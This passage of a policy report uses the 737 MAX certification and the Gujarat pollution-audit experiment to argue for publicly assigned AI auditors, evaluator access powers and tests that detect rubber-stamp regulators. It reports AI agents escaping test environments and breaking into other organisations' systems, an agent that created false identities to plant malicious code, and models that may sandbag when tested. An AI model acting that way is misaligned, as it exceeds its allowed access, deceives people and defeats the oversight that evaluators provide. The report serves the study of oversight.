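Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. According to the inspector general, it first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

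MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people (Fortune, 2025).

### What the two reviews found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, published in October 2019 by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had never presented its MCAS software to the FAA as one complete function. The FAA knew too little about the software, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The reviewers thought that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have asked for a special analysis that might have exposed the danger. The reviewers also saw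 signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. They wanted better supervision of delegated work but did not call for an end to delegation.

The House transportation committee's Democratic majority published a harsher report in September 2020. It described several cases in which Boeing employees who represented the FAA did not pass on important information they had. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

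The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Several specialists had concluded that fragments from a broken engine on the MAX could cut the cable that controls the rudder. Boeing replied that a redesign so late would be impractical, and pointed to the older 737's record in service. Managers sided with Boeing, as they did when specialists objected to the removal of some lightning protection from the wings of Boeing's 787.

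Neither override was related to the crashes. The FAA's specialists never learned enough about MCAS to object to it, so managers had no objection to overrule. Fixing the agency's management alone would not have stopped it from approving the software.

The FAA's worst decision was to let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, when it did know about MCAS. The agency estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It relied on a reminder to pilots about the emergency procedure while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after that estimate.

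### The 2020 reform and delegation to Boeing today

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve each person a large manufacturer picks to act on the FAA's behalf, and to give those people a direct contact among FAA specialists. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, including later changes to them. For critical features that are new or unusual, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates anything. The law also penalises managers who interfere with employees acting for the FAA.

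In February 2024, an expert panel required by the same law reported on how this was working at Boeing. It found that a reorganisation had made retaliation harder, but managers could still punish these employees through their pay or layoff ranking.

The FAA had also taken back the narrower job of issuing the airworthiness certificate each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. According to View from the Wing, officials tried to return the job in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. A few months after that attempt, a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight.

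In the next, more careful attempt, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks from September 2025. The FAA (2026) reported that the findings on production quality were comparable after eight months, and that Boeing took over all the certificates on July 20, 2026. The announcement did not include the figures, and Boeing knew throughout that the FAA was comparing the weeks, but the trial was still a better test than three inspections. Inspectors who no longer issue final certificates can spend more time watching critical stages of assembly, as the FAA (2025) planned when the trial began.

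As Airways points out, the 2026 change covers individual aircraft, not approval of the design, the stage at which MCAS's flaws were missed. Boeing's unit still does some design work for the FAA, under an authorisation the agency renewed for three years in May 2025.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Regulators who distrust a company's own staff often ask for an outside auditor instead. From 1996, a court required certain factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether the auditors told the truth and whether different rules would make them more honest.

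The old system had sensible safeguards, but factories still chose and paid their auditors. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

The researchers studied 473 factories, most of them textile plants. They randomly assigned 233 to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old system.

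| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees ($510) on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees ($960) in the first year |
| Who re-checked the readings | Nobody | Staff of engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of visits, typically within a week |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000 |

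Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors who were paid 24,000 had probably not taken all the measurements.

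The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the factories with the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the difference. Average emissions at these factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest factories made the cuts.

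The extra auditing cost about $580 per factory a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefit at roughly $7,275, though they call both figures tentative. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits whom.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only the cheapest one might get a much smaller effect.

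### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Qualifications and rotation are unlikely to remove that incentive. Paying AI auditors from a levy on developers and having a public body assign them would remove it.

Random assignment of auditors would be weaker in AI because there are so few developers and auditors. If four audit firms covered six developers, each firm would soon have dealt with all six, and might be hoping to sell them other services. Assignments would also have to take expertise into account, since a firm that is good at network intrusion may know nothing about virology. But a developer still couldn't drop an auditor for writing a harsh report.

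AI audits are also harder to re-check. The engineering colleges could repeat a reading with the same equipment and compare both numbers against a legal limit. Two competent teams can test the same model and reach different results because one wrote better prompts, and there is no legal limit on how much help a model may give with a virus. Developers also update their models constantly, so a re-check would require them to keep the exact version the auditor tested, along with the full test records.

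Auditors are easier to test in AI than in pollution control in one respect. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical scheme in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a till to see whether the cashier reports it. In Gujarat, that would have meant asking factories to pollute. In AI, someone can train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and see whether auditors find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of four teams found the flaw, and the fourth had less access to the model and its training data. A regulator could use such copies to score auditors and base the accuracy bonus on their scores.

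The fall in pollution is the result that applies least to AI. Factories responded to truthful reports because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost a tenth of the factories. Even this regulator was far from strict, since about 30% of factories didn't submit an audit and most of those weren't punished. Truthful audits would help the AI Office, which can fine a developer, more than CAISI, which can't.

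### Developers' own tests

Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that AI developers already do much of the testing of their own models. They publish the results with a new model, in documents that can run to hundreds of pages. Europe's AI Act relies on this work. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice also asks them to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

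Developers can test a model while they are still training it, months before an outsider sees it, and no regulator should want them to stop. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers of the results often can't tell under what conditions a test was run, or whether the developer softened or held back bad findings. When developers let outsiders test a model, they use private contracts and have a large say in what the outsiders test and publish.

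The tests can also cause harm. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies deserve credit for disclosing these incidents, but the public knows only about those that a company noticed and chose to report.

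### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a short accord on frontier models. Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will then check the monitoring again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

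The accord that top tech firms signed on AI development is voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while the text leaves open turning the promises into law. The accord contains no penalties and does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

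On December 3, the companies agreed on some dates with Trump's Super Intelligence Force. By the end of 2026, each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first board committee review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. The order is also odd, because the auditors may start a month before the companies have standards for them to audit.

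The auditors' task is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Suppose a developer's control blocks any request that names one of 50 dangerous viruses. An auditor tries thousands of such requests, finds that the control blocks 99.9% of them, and writes a favourable report. The control works as the developer intended, but anyone can get round it by describing a virus without naming it.

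As of November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. Officials can ask about the December dates, but the auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord does not require the company to show their reports to CAISI or anyone else in government. A board committee of outside directors might well take a bad report seriously, but it also has a duty to shareholders, who would bear the cost of a delayed release.

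Some auditors of technology companies have asked for rules on their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of audit quality, and warns that a firm might audit controls it helped design. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both would gain from rules that favour established firms like theirs, but the audit prices in Gujarat suggest that the worry about undercutting is justified.

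A government that licensed auditors could refuse licences to those whose findings it expected to dislike. Trump officials used to distrust the groups best suited to evaluate models, because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". As with the choice of advisers, a government that had to give written reasons would find it harder to refuse licences on such grounds.

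### A public body over private auditors

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more thorough system in January 2026. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally, and their conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The leading developers should soon reach the second, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

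One proposal would have a non-profit body oversee the auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron led to that of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The board inspects the firms that audit American public companies and can fine or ban them.

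The audit board's record suggests that a similar body for AI auditing would help but not solve the problem. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. That overstates the general failure rate, since inspectors often pick risky audits, but the board had already been at work for 20 years. The board re-checks audits, as was done in Gujarat, where auditors were also assigned at random and paid centrally. American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying AI auditors, and for terms that stop companies from shopping around. A legislature that creates a body for AI auditing should give it the power to assign auditors from the start, before companies and auditors get used to choosing each other.

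Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, and would benefit from a larger market for audits. But the proposal also calls for a public body that could put such organisations out of business.

### Private regulators that developers choose

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining one would be voluntary, but a developer that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models. Ball, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and wants the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

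Under the plan, several bodies could try different ways of overseeing frontier developers at once, which is useful because nobody yet knows the best one. Ball would also regulate the company instead of the individual model, which makes sense when developers change their models almost every week.

The scheme's weakness is that developers pick their own regulator. If one private body demanded an extra month of testing before a release and another did not, a developer in a hurry would choose the second. Ball anticipates such a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, but they can work only if the government notices that a private body has become lax, and for that it would need its own evaluators. The legal protection makes noticing more important, because people harmed through the misuse of a certified model would lose the chance to sue its developer, and a lawsuit is one of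 the few ways to find out afterward that a certificate was worthless.

### What a regulator must keep in-house

The MAX and the Gujarat factories suggest which tasks a regulator should never give away.

| What the regulator keeps | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The decision on what counts as new or dangerous | Boeing passed MCAS off as an addition to an old system |
| One person per product who must hear about every important change | Flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but certification engineers did not |
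| A direct line to the people who run the tests, without their managers | Boeing employees who felt pressure feared the consequences of reporting it |
| The choice of auditor and control of the fee | Auditors in Gujarat reported what the factories wanted |
| Enough skill to repeat a sample of the tests | False readings went unnoticed for years |
| The power to take the work back | A company has little to lose from a careless check |

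The last row also requires the regulator to have spare capacity. The FAA could take back the job of issuing 737 MAX certificates because it had inspectors who knew how to do it.

The invented figures from the earlier example of evaluation capacity allow a rough estimate of the staff this requires. Suppose outside auditors evaluate all 27 important models in a year, and two of the regulator's staff supervise each evaluation for six weeks. That takes 324 person-weeks. If the regulator also fully repeats six of the evaluations, a little over the 20% in Gujarat, it needs another 288. If each employee provides about 29 person-weeks of evaluation a year, the regulator needs 21 evaluators, compared with 44 if it did all 27 evaluations itself.

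Delegation therefore roughly halves the number of evaluators a regulator needs, but it can't replace them entirely. With three specialists in a field, resignations are unlikely to leave it with none. Covering six fields this way takes 18 people, so a regulator with fewer than about 20 evaluators probably can't supervise delegated work properly. All the evaluators would also need access to the models, including unreleased ones, on the same terms as the auditors.

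### Whether competing auditors would do better

Supporters of private auditing can reply that this asks too much of a slow agency. Private firms can pay market salaries and hire in weeks, and a bad one can lose its customers. Supporters can even cite the Gujarat experiment, where better private audits achieved more than extra government inspections. In a second part of that experiment, the regulator's own teams raised the number of inspections at some factories from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly.

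But the private auditors improved only after the researchers stopped them from competing for the factories' business. Competition had pushed prices below the cost of doing the work, and several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or given up auditing because they couldn't do it accurately at a profit.

Other markets show the same pattern. Victor Bennett and colleagues found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) that garages in New York State passed more cars on emissions tests when they had more competitors nearby. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the rise of a third large agency in a market where companies pay for their own ratings. As that agency gained customers, the two older agencies gave more generous ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

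Auditors compete to please whoever hires them. A driver who wants to pass a test and a developer that wants to release a model both prefer a lenient examiner, while an insurer that must pay for the damage prefers an accurate one. If insurers covered the harm that AI models cause and chose the auditors, competition might reward accuracy, but insurers would first have to be willing to cover the largest risks.

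Until then, a regulator can get much of the benefit by hiring the auditors itself. Audit firms would compete for places in a pool, and the regulator would assign them to developers and pay them from the levy. It could let the firms choose their own methods but give them deadlines, which would address the complaint that agencies are slow. Each year it could test every firm on models with planted flaws and give fewer assignments to firms that missed them, however quick or cheap they were.

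## Securing access to models and information

Auditors and public evaluators can examine only what a developer shows them, so the kind of access they get limits what they can conclude. When that access depends on the developer's goodwill, they also have to worry about losing it.

### What each level of access reveals

Specialists distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model requests and read its answers. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internals, including its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as access to a copy with its safeguards removed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers and governments adopt these terms as a standard.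 Shared terms would help, because a promise of "access" can otherwise mean little more than a customer account. Evaluators also need documents that they cannot get by prompting the model, above all training records and incident reports.

| Access | What an evaluator can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How hard it is for a customer to get harmful help from the model on sale | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
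| Copy with safeguards off | What the model is able to do | How often the safeguards would stop it |
| Internals | Whether the model may be holding back or reacting to being tested | How far to trust the methods for reading internals, which are still imperfect |
| Training records and incident reports | Whether the model saw the test questions in training, and whether a failure has happened before | Anything the developer did not notice or write down |

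Suppose a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If it gave correct instructions with its safeguards off, an evaluator would know it had the ability. Bad instructions would be inconclusive, because the model may lack the knowledge or may have detected the test and underperformed. The evaluator would have to examine the model's internals to tell these two cases apart. Training records would also help, since the model is more likely to lack the knowledge if the developer kept virology papers out of the training data.

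Deeper access may also have helped teams find the flaw Anthropic planted in an experiment, since the only team that missed it had less access than the others.

AISI ran 122 cyber tests over four days in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards disabled. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to win over a maintainer. The tests showed what these models can do under those conditions, but the 8% of runs with unauthorised actions is not an estimate of the rate in customers' sessions.

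Evaluators also need enough time and access to the version that customers will get. At a July hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard pointed out that AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it had only interim results from a compressed testing window. Narayan, the AI minister, disputed the suggestion that AISI had not evaluated the models and offered the committee more detail, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Both could be right, because AISI can run a full set of tests on an early version and still know little about safeguards that the developer changes the week before release.

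### How a body might soften its findings

A body that can examine models only with developers' consent may soften its work to keep that access, even if no developer threatens to withdraw it. A director who wants to see next month's model may call a flaw "moderate" instead of "serious," or accept two weeks of testing when the work needs six. The director may also let the developer fix a flaw before the report is published and then not mention it. Each choice can have an innocent explanation, so a single report will be weak evidence that the director was protecting access.

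Nobody has publicly shown that AISI does this, and its July results were very unwelcome to developers. Of the 19 unauthorised actions, 17 involved Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Findings like these are better evidence of candour than findings about a model's abilities, because a report that a model is unusually good at hacking may alarm ministers but also advertises the model.

Less than a month after those results became public, Anthropic launched a model without giving AISI early access. Retaliation seems unlikely, since Anthropic also excluded everyone else outside the United States, and OpenAI kept giving AISI early access. But AISI's director almost certainly noticed how easily access can stop.

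A regulator that needs developers' consent to test their models may grade the flaws it finds too leniently. One way to check is to have outsiders grade the same flaws without knowing who built the models. Suppose the regulator rates 12 of 30 flaws in these models as serious and the outsiders rate 20 as serious, but both rate 20 of 30 as serious in open-weight models, which anyone can download without permission. The regulator is then probably going easier on the developers it depends on. However, outsiders may guess the developer from the details, and a smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

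The body should also keep every draft and a log of the changes that developers request. An auditor could compare the first draft with the published version to check whether the body dropped subjects or shortened tests after a developer complained. A parliamentary committee could ask for the same log, but it may have trouble getting a meeting. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI in September that it had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

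### Britain's access to American models

For almost three years after AISI's launch, the British government was content for it to rely on developers' consent. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

The arrangement worked well in April 2026, when AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Within days, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* warned that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model AISI had previously assessed. AISI also estimated that frontier models' abilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. EU officials, by contrast, had met Anthropic four or five times by May without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants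 to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In June, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

A US Commerce Department order cut off foreign users of two AI models until Washington lifted the controls on July 1. That month, the Commons science committee warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

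On September 1, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the first of its models that AISI could not test before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, explained in a letter to Byrne that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as soon as possible (Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*).

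Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official called this the policy for "every new frontier model," according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's early look at Astra fits that policy only if American testers had seen it first.

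On October 12, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again. The government has not published any guarantee that this will last.

### Whether Britain should compel access

In July 2026, before AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a dedicated regulator with legal powers to make developers hand over models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when models cause harm. It argued that AISI has world-class technical capacity but relies on companies' cooperation and has no link to regulatory action, so Britain can identify a risk without being able to prevent it (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)).

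Narayan had defended the voluntary system at the hearing five days earlier. He argued that what matters is whether Britain sees the models, and that Britain alone outside the United States had early access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had secured such access by law. He thought Britain had obtained it because AISI's skill made granting it useful to the companies. He still called the access "very tenuous" and did not rule out a statute.

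His argument was good in July. AISI had seen Mythos months before the EU's legal powers began, and companies may do more for a helpful tester than for a regulator whose requests all go through their lawyers. But AISI lost access in September even though it was just as skilled as before.

A British law might not have helped in September either. Britain could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them there, but only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had no British sales to lose. If a model were on general sale, a developer facing conflicting British and American orders would probably obey the American one and delay its British launch. The University of Surrey has published advice that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would come from the government that can block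 access, though a president could break it too.

A legal power to demand access would be more useful in everyday testing. If a developer offered AISI a week with an early version of a model, AISI could insist on six weeks with the final version. It could also publish a harsh report without worrying about losing access to the next model. To keep the benefits of cooperation, Parliament could limit the power to cases where a developer refuses a reasonable request.

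The government has moved in this direction. In August, Narayan said stricter regulation was possible if voluntary testing no longer protected the public enough (McCann, 2026, *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*). By November, the government had tabled its clause on inspections and tests. Parliament would still have to pass the clause, and ministers would have to decide whether a test covers only the model or also the tools and permissions that turn it into an agent.

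### The AI Office's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the legal powers that AISI lacks. Article 91 of the EU AI Act covers requests for documents and information, Article 92 covers evaluations, and Article 93 covers corrective measures.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from a developer | It gets the developer's own account |
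| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | It must consult the member states' AI Board, and needs one of two grounds |
| 93 | Require a developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk, in serious cases by withdrawing the model | Developers don't need its approval before launch |

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information from an Article 91 request is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk at European level, for instance after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. On the first ground, the Office has to send questions and wait for answers before it can evaluate the model. The second is quicker, and the Office would be wise to use it for a dangerous new release.

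The Commission has also adopted a regulation on how it carries out evaluations. An earlier draft would have let it inspect model weights and the computers that host them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. As written, that draft allowed deeper access than a developer is likely to give voluntarily.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives August 29, which can't be right because a Commission spokesman had already said by August 26 that more than 30 companies had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The later date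 probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote that weekend, which AFP quoted in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The letters were titled "Simple request for information," so they were requests, not formal Commission decisions. According to Mondaq, a company may decline a simple request about an AI system, such as a finished product, but a developer of a general-purpose model risks a fine for ignoring an Article 91 request. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that such requests would become mandatory in August, according to Pisonero Hernández.

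The EU AI Office sent questions on safety to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Office asked the first group how they protect their models from theft, how they monitor them after release, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' advice. These questions are useful because the answers should show whether outside evaluators got more than ordinary customer access and a week's notice.

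On November 6, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. In one case, two OpenAI models generated more than 700 agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Virkkunen said companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. In those cases, regulators can't get the information by legally requiring companies to report it.

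According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter from think tanks, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, such as their test results and how much computing power they used.

The law may not require developers to report serious incidents involving unreleased models, where the Office most needs information. The reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI said that an internal research model it never released was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The Act also exempts some research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes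 could still count as a failure to assess risks. If that argument fails, developers could withhold information about their most capable models from the Office until launch.

The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, and is in close contact with both companies about them (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). Four months after its powers began, the Office had made good use of its right to ask questions but had announced no evaluation under Article 92. AISI had no such rights but had tested several frontier models that year because it had the staff and computers.

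### Free credits from the companies

A government can come to depend on developers for more than test access. The October funding package that promised AISI another £120 million included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will also support Britain's biosecurity work with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye.

The offer is useful, and it probably costs the companies less than £200 million, since running a model usually costs less than its list price. But £200 million is twice the government's own spending on the lab. If the credits lasted four years, they would be worth up to £50 million a year, about three quarters of AISI's yearly budget.

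The credits are for biosecurity work and don't directly fund AISI's evaluators, but they could influence the government above them. If AISI found that a new OpenAI model helps beginners grow dangerous viruses, ministers would have to decide how to respond while a national laboratory was relying on OpenAI's models to defend against the same viruses. That reliance could make ministers reluctant to act against OpenAI, even if the company never mentioned the credits.

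Refusing the gift of credits would be excessive, but the government can make it harder to use as leverage. A contract should fix the amount and the end date, and bar either company from withdrawing them because of anything a public body publishes. The lab should check regularly that it could move its work to another company's model or an open-weight one, and the Treasury should know what that would cost.

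AISI has to rely on developers for access to unreleased models, but it can buy access to released ones like any other customer. It should do so through accounts the developer can't recognise, so that it can check whether the public is getting the model it tested.

### Secrecy and security

Developers and governments have legitimate reasons to limit access. Someone who stole a model's weights from an evaluator could strip out the safeguards and run the model anywhere. When OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May, a journalist asked how officials would stop it from falling into the wrong hands. The Commission's spokesman promised only to take the necessary precautions. Evaluators can also do damage without a theft, as AISI's July tests nearly did.

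RUSI's paper recommends giving evaluators only the access and data they need, for a limited time, but warns against letting security concerns hinder safety-critical testing. Precautions should get stricter with each level of access. Evaluators who use the public interface add almost no risk. A copy of the model without safeguards should run on isolated machines, with no internet connection unless the test needs one. For most purposes, evaluators can study the weights on the developer's premises. But the developer may watch the tests and train its next model to pass them, so the evaluators should control the machine and keep the logs.

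The White House gave a different reason for delay, saying it wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models. That can justify a short delay if a model is good at finding flaws in software. The reason is much weaker for a model already on public sale, because attackers can use it while British evaluators wait. Even then, officials could reasonably withhold a copy without safeguards for longer. An agreement between the two governments could limit the delay to 30 days, the maximum in President Trump's scheme for early access, and require Washington to give AISI written reasons for any longer delay.

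## Publishing findings and making them count

Evaluators can have all the access they need and still reach a verdict that is useless to the public. A low refusal rate is a poor test of whether a body is a rubber stamp, though critics usually rely on it. A better test requires only simple arithmetic.

### How to recognise a rubber stamp

A regulator is a rubber stamp if it approves unsafe models almost as often as safe ones. The public then learns almost nothing about a model's safety from the regulator's approval.

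Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. Body A flags 80% of the unsafe models and 5% of the safe ones, while Body B flags 10% of the unsafe models and 1% of the safe ones. Neither approves a model it has flagged.

| | Body A | Body B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models flagged | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Safe models flagged | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Models approved | 875 | 981 |
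| Unsafe models among those approved | 20 (2.3%) | 90 (9.2%) |
| Approval rate for unsafe models divided by the rate for safe ones | 0.21 | 0.91 |

A hospital that picked one of the 1,000 models at random would have a 10% chance of getting an unsafe one. Choosing only from models that A approved would cut that risk to 2.3%, while choosing from those B approved would barely reduce it, to 9.2%.

The ratio in the last row is 0 for a body that never approves an unsafe model and 1 for a body that approves every model. It doesn't depend on how many of the submitted models are unsafe, which is useful because nobody knows that figure for frontier models. Refusing more models does not by itself lower the ratio. A body that refused half of all models by tossing a coin would look far tougher than A but would score 1.

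The refusal rate can mislead because developers may fix faults before the final decision. It seems a fair guide in the example, where A refuses 12.5% of models and B only 1.9%. But if A tells developers what it found, they might repair the 80 unsafe models it flagged and show that the other 45 were harmless. A would then approve all 1,000 models, and its refusal rate would be zero, lower than B's, even though only 2% of the models on sale would be unsafe.

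Leonard Sacks and colleagues followed 302 new drug applications in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (2014). The FDA approved half of them on the first attempt and almost three quarters in the end. Counting only the final refusals would miss the 71 drugs that the agency first turned down and later approved.

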